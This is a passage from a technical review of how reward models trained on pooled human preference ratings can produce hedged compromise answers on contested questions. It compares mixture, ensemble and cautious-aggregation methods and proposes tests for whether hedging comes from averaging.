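Caution can also create an averaging artifact that pooled comparisons would not. Suppose the answers also include B, the frank case against closure, which A's supporters rate 1 and A's opponents rate 5. If raters are perfectly consistent, the pooled scores tie, and a model trained on either camp alone would choose that camp's favourite. A cautious rule applied to the predicted spreads for both camps chooses C, which is nobody's first choice.

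That may still be a defensible choice, since no camp gets an answer it rates 1. Zou and colleagues also found that, on the prompts that divided people most, cautiously chosen answers got higher average human scores than a baseline, with less disagreement. But a rule that avoids wide spreads in ratings can't distinguish a harmful answer from a harmless one that half the raters dislike. Siththaranjan and colleagues' test used harmful requests and ordinary helpfulness comparisons, so it doesn't show how many frank answers to contested questions the rule would reject.

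Caution is easier to justify when the spread reflects errors in the reward model. Fang and colleagues found that answers chosen by a lower quantile scored higher on a separate, stronger reward model. But that model gives each answer a single number, so its scores don't measure whether a divided population was better off. Wang and colleagues subtracted 0.4 standard deviations from the mean when choosing among candidate answers, and accuracy rose by at most 0.38 percentage points.

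### Other uses of the spread

Developers can use the spread to find prompts that need a person's attention, instead of turning it into a penalty. Zhang and colleagues searched the WildBench benchmark this way, running their five-score classifier on answers from five leading models and averaging the results for each prompt. They recommend removing the most divisive prompts from general tests of ability, so that models don't lose marks for following a reasonable policy that differs from the judge's.

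A chatbot could also ask the user a question when the predicted scores are too spread out for it to choose an answer. Wang and colleagues tested a similar idea by letting their reward model skip comparisons in which the two predicted distributions overlapped most. When it skipped 30% of them, its accuracy on helpfulness comparisons rose from 80.8% to 88.1%. A clarifying question makes sense if raters disagreed because they read the request differently or wanted different lengths. For the main street, the chatbot could ask whether the user wants an overview or the best case for one side. However, it would need information about why the scores are spread out, and the spread alone doesn't provide that.

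Another option is to offer several answers, such as A and B together, instead of C. To choose a good set, a developer has to know whether the people who dislike A like B. Suppose A and B each get 5 from half the raters and 1 from the other half. If different halves like them, offering both gives everybody an answer they rate 5. If the same half likes both, the other half gets only answers they rate 1. A model that predicts each answer's scores separately makes the same predictions in both cases.

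*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) offers a way to tell these cases apart. It proves that, once the arbitrary scale is fixed, raters' choices among three answers at a time are enough to recover the answers' average values and their covariances. The covariances measure whether the same raters tend to like two answers. A developer could then learn that A and B appeal to different people, but would still not know which of them a particular user would prefer.

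## Methods that learn separate rewards for groups of raters

A mixture reward model fits a separate reward model to each group or type of rater, to try to capture which raters like an answer as well as whether it divides them. If supporters and opponents of closing the main street each had their own model, one would rank A first and the other B, and neither would rank C first. But datasets seldom label the groups, so developers have to infer them from the raters' choices, which usually requires several choices known to come from the same person.

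### Asking the same rater twice

A 50–50 vote can mean that raters firmly disagree or that they have no preference. Asking each rater again distinguishes the two cases, because raters with firm preferences repeat their choice, while indifferent raters repeat theirs only half the time.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, measure this as the rate at which two different raters disagree minus the rate at which one rater disagrees with their own earlier answer. A rater who chooses A with probability p gives two different answers with probability 2p(1 − p) when asked twice, so the difference between the two rates is twice the variance of p across raters. The difference is 50 points for the firmly split population and zero for the indifferent one. If half the raters choose A 80% of the time and the other half choose it 20% of the time, the difference is 50 − 32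 = 18 points.

The calculation assumes that a rater's two answers are related only through the rater's lasting preference. People who remember their first answer may repeat it to be consistent, which would make indifferent raters appear to have firm preferences. Developers could reduce this problem by leaving a long gap between the two questions.

Repeats also can't distinguish raters who waver from raters who see a tie but have to pick something. Saravanan and colleagues show that letting raters abstain separates these cases. They suggest averaging out the wavering, personalising where raters firmly differ, and asking for more information where raters can't choose. Their simulations combined 512 ordinary votes per question with up to 64 repeated pairs and 64 votes that allowed abstention. Only the three kinds of data together were enough to identify the right remedy reliably.

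### Linking answers to different questions

Repeating a question shows whether raters differ on it, but not which opinions go together. Suppose half the raters want an answer that favours closure, and half want a short answer. The same people may want both, or the two preferences may be unrelated. If each rater answers only one question, both cases give a 50–50 split on each issue. If each rater answers one question on each issue, the answers reveal two kinds of rater in the first case and four in the second.

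*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. In its model, an answer is a list of features, and a rater's value for it is a weighted sum of those features. One comparison per rater reveals the average weights but not how much they vary between raters. Two comparisons per rater reveal the whole distribution of weights, however many groups it contains.

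Ge and colleagues' first result seems to conflict with the earlier finding that anonymous votes can't reveal the average value of an answer. The results differ because Ge and colleagues give every rater's weights the same overall length, so no group can care more about everything than another does. They also assume that developers can find a pair of answers that differ in any chosen combination of features, which may not be possible with real answers.

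A single comparison is enough to distinguish an indifferent population from a firmly divided one if raters also report whether their preference is strong. Both populations split 50–50, but only the divided one reports strong preferences. MultiPref's labels already record preference strength. Halpern and colleagues note in their survey of social choice that the time a rater takes to choose can also indicate how strong the preference is.

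Another option is to ask raters to pick the best of three answers. As the theory section showed, raters split equally between the rankings A, C, B and B, C, A produce the same pairwise votes as raters split equally between C, A, B and B, A, C. But when choosing from all three, the first group never picks C and the second picks it half the time. These choices therefore show directly whether a middle answer is anyone's favourite. As the previous section noted, they can also show whether raters who like one answer tend to like another.

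Full rankings contain still more information. A ranking of six items implies 15 pairwise comparisons, all from one person. Myers and colleagues build on a theorem by Zhao and colleagues about raters who pick their favourite item with probability proportional to exp(reward), then pick again from the rest until none are left. With enough rankings of K items, developers can recover M groups, their sizes and their rewards if

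M ≤ ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋!

where the half-brackets mean rounding down and the exclamation mark is a factorial. For K = 6 the limit is 2! = 2 groups, and for K = 8 it is 3! = 6. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, so shorter rankings might also work. With pairwise comparisons alone, there are mixtures that no amount of data can separate.

An advantage of rankings is that developers don't need to know who gave each one. Myers and colleagues consider this important because one person can have several sets of preferences. Their example is a usually timid driver who drives more aggressively when in a hurry. A method that assigns each person to one group would average this driver's two styles.

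### Sorting raters into groups

Chakraborty and colleagues' MaxMin-RLHF does assign each rater to one group. It uses expectation-maximisation, a standard method for fitting a model when some of the relevant facts are hidden. Here the hidden fact is each rater's group. Developers choose the number of groups, start with one reward model for each, and then repeat two steps:

1. For each rater, multiply together the probabilities that a reward model gives to all of that rater's choices. Assign the rater to the model with the highest product.
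2. Retrain each reward model on the choices of the raters assigned to it.

The first step, assigning raters to groups, requires enough choices from each rater. Suppose two groups' reward models always disagree, and a rater agrees with their own group's model 70% of the time. The method would then put the rater in the wrong group 30% of the time with one comparison, 16% with five, and 5% with fifteen.

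Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method with raters simulated by GPT-4, which followed written descriptions of each group's preferences. They built three datasets, each with two groups of 40 raters. In each group, 30 supplied training data and 10 were held out for testing. After four rounds, the method had put every rater in the correct group.

A single reward model trained on one of the datasets did worse for the smaller group as the groups became more unequal in size. With equal groups, it correctly predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. At ten to one, it correctly predicted 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's. Accuracy below 50% for the minority suggests that the model had learned the majority's preferences rather than a compromise.

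The figures for equal groups also suggest that the users agreed fairly often, since a single score can't be right for both groups when they disagree. If both groups judged the same pairs and always followed their preferences, they would have to agree on at least 37% of the pairs for a single score to reach accuracies of 67% and 70%.

Chakraborty and colleagues then used the rewards to train Tulu2-7B, a small open language model. For 50 prompts, GPT-4 compared the trained model's answers with those the model gave before this training, judging by each group's preferences. The table gives the win rates for the first and second group in each dataset.

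| Dataset | Single reward, ratio 10:1 | Single reward, equal groups | MaxMin |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 55.1% and 45.1% | 56.0% and 52.0% | 57.5% and 60.0% |
| P2 | 54.0% and 46.0% | 53.7% and 54.0% | 54.5% and 56.0% |
| P3 | 56.0% and 45.0% | 55.9% and 52.6% | 57.8% and 55.6% |

The data for MaxMin seem to have been evenly balanced, so the middle column is a fairer comparison than the single reward trained on unbalanced data, which MaxMin appears to beat by a wide margin. In the middle column, five of the six gains are below three points, and the largest is eight. A win rate measured on 50 prompts has a standard error of about seven points, so these gains are weak evidence that the separate rewards improved the answers, even though the method sorted the raters perfectly.

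### Why MaxMin can choose the hedge

MaxMin-RLHF learns a separate reward model for each group of raters but trains only one policy. At each step, it finds the group whose reward model gives the current policy the lowest average score, and adjusts the policy to raise that score. Every user gets the same policy, so nobody has to work out which group a user belongs to.

The rule can select a compromise even when pooled voting would not. Suppose 95% of raters value A at 1 and B at 0, the other 5% value them the other way round, and everybody values the hedge C at 0.55. Pooled votes from raters who never waver put A first, and A also has the highest average value, 0.95. But A gives the smaller group nothing. Alternating equally between A and B gives each group 0.5, and C gives each group 0.55, so MaxMin picks C. (This ignores the penalty for drifting from the base policy.)

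If C were worth 0.45, the rule would alternate between A and B instead. Group size doesn't affect either result. This protects small minorities, but it also lets a group of 5% move everybody else from an answer worth 1 to one worth 0.55.

The policy that maximises the lowest score is also the best policy for some weighted average of the groups' rewards. In this example, both groups get a weight of one half, despite their different sizes. Neither group alone would rank C first, so C is an averaging artifact, although the developers deliberately chose a rule that can produce it.

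A combined answer can sometimes give both groups what they want. In the GPT-2 experiment described earlier, one group wanted positive text and the other wanted short text, and MaxMin produced text that was both positive and short.

MaxMin also has to compare scores between groups, but raters' ordinary comparisons of answers don't put those scores on a common scale. Adding the same amount to all of one group's scores leaves its predicted votes unchanged, but it can change which group counts as worst off. The published algorithm compares the learned scores directly, so without a common scale, its choice of which group to protect may depend partly on arbitrary features of the reward models.

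### Inferring a user's preferences from a few answers

Poddar and colleagues' variational preference learning describes each rater by a short list of numbers, z, and doesn't require a fixed number of groups. A neural network called an encoder uses some of the rater's choices to infer a probability distribution over z, which is wide when those choices leave the rater's preferences unclear. A reward model then scores each answer using a value of z drawn from this distribution.

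Developers train both parts together. For each rater, they feed a few labelled comparisons to the encoder and minimise

loss = −log P(rater's choice given z) + KL(encoder's distribution ‖ prior)

averaged over draws of z. The first term rewards values of z that help to predict the rater's choices. The second keeps the encoder close to a fixed starting distribution, the prior, unless the choices give it a reason to move. In the language experiments, a pretrained language model first converts each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, and the encoder combines the rater's comparisons into a single summary.

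The main language test, described in the first section, had one simulated user who cared about helpfulness and one who cared about honesty. Poddar and colleagues built it from UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers scored on several qualities. They also made a version with four users, each judging answers by a different quality. The table shows how often each reward model predicted a user's choice.

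| Test | Pooled reward | Predicted spread of rewards | Inferred user type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two users, GPT-2 | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
| Two users, Llama-2-7B | 47.2% | 49.5% | 76.4% |
| Four users, GPT-2 | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |
| Cats against dogs, GPT-2 | 63.3% | 70.6% | 100% |

Inferring the user's type clearly helps, but the two-user test is easy. The users disagreed on every pair, so a single answer could in principle identify the user. The method still got roughly 25% of choices wrong, and these errors therefore reflect the difficulty of learning to recognize helpfulness and honesty more than uncertainty about the user. With four users, the gain over the pooled model shrank to eight points.

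At deployment, a new user would answer between two and eight survey questions, and the policy would adapt to the inferred z. The method can tolerate some mistakes in the survey, since it still beat the earlier ones when Poddar and colleagues flipped a quarter of the answers at random. In simulated robot tasks, choosing the most informative questions halved the number of questions needed.

When half the survey answers were flipped, so that they gave no information about the user, the method did only as well as the pooled reward model. A user who skips the survey might therefore get much the same responses as under pooling, including any compromise that pooling favours.

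Poddar and colleagues also had trouble comparing scores between users, because different values of z produced rewards on very different scales. They replaced each answer's raw reward with the average probability that the user would prefer that answer to others, which is a Borda score computed for a single user. This score always lies between 0 and 1, so it would also give MaxMin a common scale, but it ignores how strongly a user feels.

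These language tests measure the accuracy of reward models. They don't show whether a chatbot trained with the method would write fewer hedged answers.

### Reward models that split as the raters do

Both methods require a record of which choices came from the same rater. The method in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) needs several votes on each pair of answers, but not the raters' identities. It trains a set of reward models, called an ensemble, and gives each one a weight. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the weighted share of models that score one answer higher equals the share of raters who prefer it. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, models with 60% of the total weight should score A higher.

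Training adds one model at a time. The first model learns the vote shares. For each later model, the developers subtract the ensemble's current prediction from each share, train the new model on the remainder, and readjust all the weights. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, but the number of models needed for an average squared error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε.

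Halpern and colleagues tested this with Llama-3-8B on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Two to four models together often matched the vote shares more closely than any single model that casts one definite vote per pair, and the gains tapered off at around six. That baseline is fairly easy to beat because a definite vote can't represent a split. When raters divide 60–40, a definite vote for A has a squared error of 0.16, while an ordinary reward model that predicts a 60% chance of A has none. The experiment therefore shows that a few definite rankings can reproduce divided votes, but not that they predict votes better than a single reward model trained on the pooled ratings.

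The models in each ensemble also ranked new answers differently, including answers to controversial questions. But the models may not correspond to real groups of people, because many populations produce the same pairwise votes. This matters a lot for compromise answers. In the theory section's example, three equal groups want the street closed (X), open (Y) or open only to buses (Z), and all three rank the hedge (m) second. The ensemble below reproduces all their pairwise votes.

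| Ranking by the reward model | Weight |
|---|---|
| m, X, Y, Z | 1/3 |
| m, Z, Y, X | 1/3 |
| X, Y, Z, m | 1/6 |
| Z, Y, X, m | 1/6 |

Models with two thirds of the weight prefer the hedge to each alternative, and the other pairs split evenly. These proportions match the raters' exactly. Yet models with two thirds of the weight rank the hedge first, although no rater does, so a chatbot that followed a model drawn at random from the ensemble would usually hedge. It is unclear whether the training procedure would find this ensemble or a more faithful one, since both fit the data perfectly. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise votes can't guarantee that an answer comes first in the right share of the models. Asking raters to pick the best of three answers would expose the error here.

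The paper proves that developers can discard models that disagree unusually often with the population while keeping the ensemble fairly well calibrated. But this rule, meant to remove extreme views, could also remove a consistent minority, which would bring back majority dominance. If 10% of raters disagree with the other 90% about everything, a model of the 10% disagrees with a randomly chosen rater 90% of the time, compared with 10% for a model of the majority.

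### Estimating the population without forming groups

The most general method from 2026, by Ge and colleagues, does not use groups. Developers ask many raters to make two comparisons each, estimate the averages, variances and higher moments of the raters' weights, and then choose answers according to a goal they have set. The work is theoretical and relies on the assumptions described earlier, but it makes the choice of goal explicit.

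One goal is to maximize an answer's average value minus a multiple of its standard deviation. Like the cautious rules in the previous section, this goal can produce a compromise even when the estimate of the raters' disagreement is perfectly accurate.

Another goal is to choose the set of answers with the highest average value, counting only the answer in the set that each rater likes best. With two camps and two answers, the best set is A and B, and the hedge adds nothing. Now suppose there are three equal groups but still only two answers, and each group values its own favourite at 1 and the other groups' favourites at 0. Two favourites give an average value of 2/3. One favourite plus a hedge worth h to the other two groups gives (1 + 2h)/3, which is higher if h is above 0.5. A hedge can therefore belong in the best set when there are more groups than answers.

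### What the user receives

A developer with several reward models can train a policy for each but must still decide what a user sees. Halpern and colleagues describe four options, which would work as follows for the main street.

| Deployment | What a user gets | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Choose by user | A or B, depending on the user's stated or inferred view | May reinforce what the user already believes |
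| Sample one policy | A on some occasions and B on others | A user who asks once sees only one side |
| Show several answers | Both A and B | More to read, and small groups may be left out |
| Merge the answers | One statement that combines A and B | Blends the positions again |

Only merging, which resembles the Habermas Machine, is designed to produce compromise answers. The other three can still produce a compromise if one of the reward models favours it, as in the ensemble above.

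For highly contested or sensitive issues, Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer, or sometimes a refusal, is often safer than reproducing the population's split, though they warn that neutral wording can hide its own bias. A developer could therefore learn separate rewards for every camp and still choose to have the chatbot give answer C.

### When the groups are wrong

If the developer uses too few groups, the compromise can return within one of them. Suppose the three groups from the earlier example, with favourites X, Y and Z, are split between only two reward models, one trained on ratings from X's supporters and the other on ratings from everybody else. The second model still pools two conflicting groups. Among those raters, the hedge ties with Y and with Z and beats X every time, so the model ranks it first, with a Borda score of 0.67 against 0.58 for Y or Z.

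With too many groups, each reward model learns from fewer labels, and a single camp may end up with two models. If a chatbot samples its policies equally often, splitting A's supporters into two identical groups raises A's share from a half to two thirds. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out that the effect of equal weights depends on how the groups are defined. Weighting each policy by the number of raters in its group avoids this problem. MaxMin isn't affected, because duplicating a group doesn't change the lowest score.

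Good predictions don't prove that the groups are real. Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking whether the same groups appear when developers resample the data, whether the groups predict answers to new questions, and whether they improve on predictions from simple facts about the raters. They also suggest including questions on which people agree, because a method built to find differences may exaggerate them. Few datasets are large enough for these checks. Poddar and colleagues used simulated users because no large dataset of preferences from diverse people had enough choices from each person.

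Personalised answers may also confirm users' existing views, as the section on accepting compromises discussed. Halpern and colleagues give this as one reason to keep ensembles small, since a few shared policies can't be tailored to each person. An encoder adds another risk because it uses whatever correlations it finds. If raters who liked short answers also tended to oppose closing the street, a user who chose short answers in a survey might get an argument against closure, even if they had never expressed a view on it.

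## How to test whether a hedged answer comes from averaging

The most direct way to find out whether a hedge is an averaging artifact is to train a separate model on each group of raters and compare how often these models and the pooled model hedge. Retraining is expensive and easy to misread, so it makes sense to run some cheaper checks first. A full sequence would be:

1. Ask raters the same question twice, to check that their disagreement is real.
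2. Look at individual raters' scores, to see whether a middling average hides two camps.
3. Have the reward model score a hedge beside two committed answers of the same length and content.
4. Ask each group to compare the pooled model's answer with one from a model trained on that group alone.
5. Retrain on one group at a time, and on agreed pairs only, and compare hedging rates.

Researchers have published repeat ratings, both sides' opinions of the same answers, and models trained on data from a single group. No published experiment appears to have compared how much single-group models and models trained on pooled data hedge on contested questions, so the designs for the last two tests are inferred from related work.

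### Checking that the disagreement is real

If raters contradict one another mostly because they are guessing, there are no opposing preferences to average. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up a rating on the spot because the task requires one. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, they found 44 cases in which the same person gave the same answer to the same prompt scores that differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They judged that the rater had no real opinion in 25 of these cases. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

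In another 14 cases, the rater seemed to have weighed different considerations each time. One person was shown a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model and scored it 87 one time and 54 another. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the answer could look either balanced or evasive.

They also studied PluriHarms, in which people score how harmful prompts are. When they removed the least consistent raters, the majority's verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so the filter removed a more permissive group as well as some noise. Someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which may explain part of the difference. A developer who filters raters this way should check that the filter isn't removing the raters on one side of a disagreement.

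People repeat firm preferences more consistently than slight ones. In a small study in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 73.9% of the time if they had first called it much better, and 58.6% if they had called it slightly better.

The previous section's measure of lasting disagreement subtracts how often raters contradict themselves from how often they contradict one another. On a pair that splits evenly, two raters disagree half the time. The repeat rates above would then leave about 24 points of lasting disagreement for strong preferences, out of a possible 50, and 9 points for slight ones. (Some of the people who failed to repeat a choice had probably switched to a tie, so these figures may be a little low.)

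Raters whose own judgments are inconsistent can still lead a model to give a compromise answer, as the theory section showed. If a developer removes these raters and the hedging disappears, it may have depended on their inconsistency.

Repeat ratings also don't reveal when raters consistently interpret an instruction differently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean supportive, each will repeat their own choices. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters or checking statistically whether the same question works differently for different groups.

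### Looking behind the average

The next step is to find answers that the pooled model scores near the middle and look at individual raters' scores for them. If averaging explains the hedge in the main-street example, the ratings for A and B should each have two peaks, one from supporters and one from opponents, while the ratings for C should have a single peak in between. If the ratings for C also have two peaks, then some raters want a balanced answer and others dislike it, and C's score would come partly from people who like it best.

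Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected suitable data for this test in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They asked 7,434 Americans for their positions on four of 20 divisive issues, then had each person rate one AI answer on each of those issues. Some answers argued for one side, while others gave a short paragraph from each side and ended by acknowledging the trade-offs. People gave the balanced answers high marks 42% of the time and low marks 4%, compared with 34% and 14% for the one-sided answers. Many people evidently liked the balanced answers rather than merely tolerating them.

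Most preference datasets have too few raters per answer to show two peaks reliably. If three raters each pick a score of 2, 3 or 4 at random, there is a 22% chance that they will give at least one 2, at least one 4 and no 3s, which looks like a split between two groups.

Unequal numbers of raters can also create false differences between groups. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compares how closely models' predictions match the ratings of different demographic groups. When every group had one rating per item, the gaps shrank substantially for models without instruction training, and a few reversed.

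### Scoring a hedge beside two committed answers

Stray and colleagues' ratings show how people judge a balanced answer and an answer from each side. The table gives the average approval of GPT-5.4's answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The default answer is what the model wrote when it wasn't told to take a side or be balanced.

| Answer | People on the more conservative side | People on the more liberal side |
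|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Default | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Each side liked its own answer best, but the balanced answer had the highest average across the two sides, at 0.685 against 0.61 for each one-sided answer. On a scale where the opposing side's answer is worth 0 to a person and their own side's is worth 1, the balanced answer is worth 0.78 to each side, above the theory section's break-even point of 0.5 for two equal camps. So the conditions for an averaging artifact seem to hold on many American political questions.

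This is a rough estimate, because each person saw one answer per issue and never chose between answers. It also varies by issue. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the one that took their side, so a hedged answer could easily lose to a one-sided one.

The remaining step is to have a reward model score such answers. A balanced answer usually differs from a one-sided one in length, tone and the facts it mentions, and any of these might affect the score. One solution is to write three answers that list the same six considerations in the same order and differ only in the last sentence. The first recommends closing the street, the second recommends leaving it open, and the third says that it depends on what the town values. Any difference in score must then come from that sentence.

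Researchers have used similar pairs to study other features of wording. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) had open reward models score the same sentence with and without the phrase "rather than", and found that the models favoured the phrase. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) pairs hedged and confident answers to 100 job-interview questions, keeping the content equivalent. These studies look at style or expressions of doubt, but the same approach would work for hedges about values.

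Developers also need to check that the answers meant to be committed actually take a side, because some in Chua and colleagues' study did not. That study also used a different language model for each stance, so it is hard to separate the effect of the stance from the quality of the model's writing. Stray and colleagues avoided this problem by having one model write both one-sided answers and the balanced one.

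The scores are most informative when separate reward models, each trained on one group's ratings, score the same three answers as the pooled model. If averaging produces the hedge, the pooled model should score it highest, while each group's model should score its own side's answer highest. If every model scores the hedge highest, both groups of raters prefer it.

### Letting each group judge the result

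A developer can also show people the pooled model's answer beside one from a model trained only on their own group's ratings. If the pooled answer is a compromise, each group should prefer its own model's answer. Under majority dominance, the larger group should have almost no preference between the two.

Stray and colleagues' data allow a rough version of this comparison, using answers that a model was told to write for each side instead of answers from group-trained models. Conservatives' approval of GPT-5.4's default answers was 0.14 lower than their approval of the answers written for their own side, while the gap among liberals was only 0.03. The default answers therefore look more like a lean toward the liberal side than a compromise.

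Grok's default answers scored 0.60 with conservatives and 0.61 with liberals, a loss of 0.14 for each side, even though Stray and colleagues found that Grok leaned liberal on some issues and conservative on others. Averaging over issues can therefore make a model that takes sides look like one that compromises, so developers should compare the groups' losses on each issue separately.

The group-trained models also have to represent their groups well. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, trained separate models for 13 demographic groups on American survey answers. They tested the models on new questions where the groups' most common answers differed. With the better of two training methods, a model favoured its own group's most common answer 41% of the time, up from 29% before training. If a group prefers the pooled model's answer to one from a model like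 this, the group model may represent the group poorly. Comparing both answers with one that someone wrote to argue the group's position would help to reveal this.

### Measuring hedging

Retraining experiments need a way to count hedges, and the three usual methods go wrong in different ways.

Word lists count phrases such as "might" or "it depends". They are easy to run and give the same result every time, but they can miss a confidently worded list of considerations such as answer C. They also produce false matches, at a rate that can vary between sets of texts. When Zamaraeva and colleagues checked a search for phrases of the form "X, not Y", 35% of the matches in papers from 2019 were real examples, compared with 75% in papers from 2026. If the false-match rate differed like this between two models' answers, the models could appear to hedge by different amounts even if they didn't.

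AI classifiers can recognise a list of opposing considerations, but their results depend on the definition of hedging. Amayuelas and colleagues asked an AI judge to rate hedging on a scale from 1 to 5 that counted opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty and caveats together. A frank answer that states the opposing case and then rebuts it might score as hedged on that scale.

Javed, Yanni and colleagues (2025) use a narrower definition in *Hedging and Non-Affirmation*. They asked seven models whether people of different nationalities and ethnic groups should have particular human rights. An answer counted as a hedge if it presented an opposing view, even briefly or by implication. It didn't count if it mentioned that view only to refute it strongly, or if it just described how well a country protects the right in practice. Such descriptions made up 67% of the answers in the non-hedging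 categories, so counting them as hedges could have produced a much higher hedging rate.

Their AI classifier agreed with human coders more than 90% of the time. But they seem to have used the same coded answers to write its instructions and to check them, so it may do worse on new answers. Two other AI classifiers agreed with each other almost perfectly, which suggests they are consistent, but both could be making the same mistakes.

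Human coders can judge answers in context, but they are slow, and their own views can affect which answers they call evasive. One participant in Stray and colleagues' study objected to a balanced answer about school vouchers because they thought the issue didn't have two sides. Zamaraeva and colleagues note that how readily people apply a category depends on how common it is in the sample. Coders should therefore see answers from all the models mixed together, without knowing which model wrote each one.

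Whichever method developers use, they should record separately whether an answer takes a position, how much doubt it expresses and how many viewpoints it covers. A single score may not distinguish a vague answer from one that explains both sides in detail.

### Counting the viewpoints an answer covers

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measure coverage by asking people whether an answer represents them. In their study, 1,208 Americans each wrote their own views on three questions, rated answers from eight models and voted on other participants' statements. The researchers grouped people by their votes. A group counted as covered if its members gave the answer an average of at least 4 out of 5 for representing their perspective, and

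coverage = number of groups covered / number of groups

The study found six viewpoints on gun control. An answer that represented only two of them, the most common (held by 61% of participants) and a mixed position (held by 5%), would score 2/6, or 0.33. Weighting each viewpoint by the share of participants who held it would give a score of about 0.66.

The models' average coverage was only 0.35 to 0.41, and it reached only 0.69 when a group counted as covered if any of the eight models represented it. So most groups did not feel well represented by a typical answer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models have learned to please everybody a little. An answer that every group rates 3 out of 5 gets a coverage of zero, so the measure is useful for distinguishing a bland hedge from an answer that covers the main positions properly.

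Coverage also differs from neutrality. Across seven models, those with higher coverage tended to seem more politically slanted (a correlation of −0.41), though with so few models this could easily be chance.

Counting viewpoints can mislead, because an answer could list dozens of positions that hardly anybody holds. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend also checking that people actually hold the positions. The count also depends on the amount of text, so in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026), Majer and colleagues compare models' book reviews with human samples of equal size.

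The wording of the test can also change the result. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that when the prompt reveals the user's belief, models cover fewer of the claims people make, so test prompts should leave that belief out. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) modifies the instructions for the AI judge in Poole-Dayan and colleagues' benchmark and treats this as a separate evaluation setting. Scores under the two sets of instructions aren't directly comparable.

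### Retraining on one group at a time

In an invented example, a model trained on everybody's ratings hedges on 46% of contested prompts, while models trained on each of two equal groups hedge on 20% and 22%. The single-group average is 21%, so pooling accounts for about 25 points of the hedging. If the single-group models instead hedge on 44%, pooling accounts for only about 2 points, and the rest must come from something the groups share, such as their taste, their instructions or the base policy.

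The base policy's own hedging rate is needed to separate these explanations.

| Base policy | Group 1 only | Group 2 only | Pooled | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 22% | 46% | The pooled reward favours hedges |
| 45% | 20% | 22% | 46% | The groups' labels cancel, so an old habit survives |
| 20% | 44% | 44% | 46% | Both groups like hedges or follow instructions to reward them |
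| 45% | 44% | 44% | 46% | Training hardly changes the base policy's hedging |

Pooling accounts for 25 points in each of the top two rows, but in different ways. It adds hedges when the base rate is 20%. When the base rate is 45%, pooling preserves hedging that training on either group's ratings alone would mostly have removed.

Training only on pairs that raters agree about has a weakness as a test. Suppose both groups prefer a well-written hedge to a vague one, but each likes its own side's answer more than either hedge. Removing the contested pairs discards the evidence that people want committed answers but keeps the evidence for the better hedge. The retrained model could then hedge more, even though neither group likes hedges best. Developers should therefore interpret this result alongside those of the single-group models.

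### Controls

With 500 test prompts and one answer to each, the 25-point difference has a margin of error of about 5 points. With 50 prompts, the margin is about 16 points. Training also involves chance, so developers should repeat each run with different random seeds. A single group also supplies less data than the whole population, which could change the result. As a control, Zhao and colleagues suggest dividing people into groups at random. Models trained on random halves would have as little data as the single-group models, but each half would still contain both camps. If the random-half models hedge about as often as the pooled model, the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

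Raters within a camp agree more often than the full pool does, so a reward model trained on one camp's ratings learns larger gaps between the scores of different answers. At the same optimisation strength β, the camp's policy then moves further from the base policy. Developers should therefore also compare policies that have moved equally far. Varying β also helps to distinguish the top two rows of the table, because a higher β increases hedging if the pooled reward favours hedging but has no effect if the labels cancel.

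**The base policy.** Some open projects publish a copy of the model after each stage of training. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) uses these copies to trace how readily models agree with a user's stated view. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the effect of stating a view rose from 19 to 42 points during preference optimisation. The same method could show at which stage hedging appears.

This comparison needs more than one base-policy answer per prompt. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found that aligned models tend to give longer answers that cover what the original model would have spread over several, and that prompting had a similar effect to fine-tuning. An answer that combines A and B can therefore appear without any training on ratings, so developers should also test the base policy with a prompt that asks for a helpful, complete answer.

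Developers can have raters judge the same pairs under different instructions, for example with and without a request to reward humility. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that telling models to be honest made them use "rather than" more often, so an instruction can encourage a habit it doesn't mention. The source of the labels matters too, since Liang and colleagues' image models learned to hedge from an AI judge's preferences.

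If the raters in a group disagree with each other, hedging that comes from pooling their ratings will look in the test like a taste for hedged answers. Demographic groups are often divided like this. Stray and colleagues instead sorted people by their position on each issue, and found that many didn't take the same political side on every issue.

### What the published retraining experiments measured

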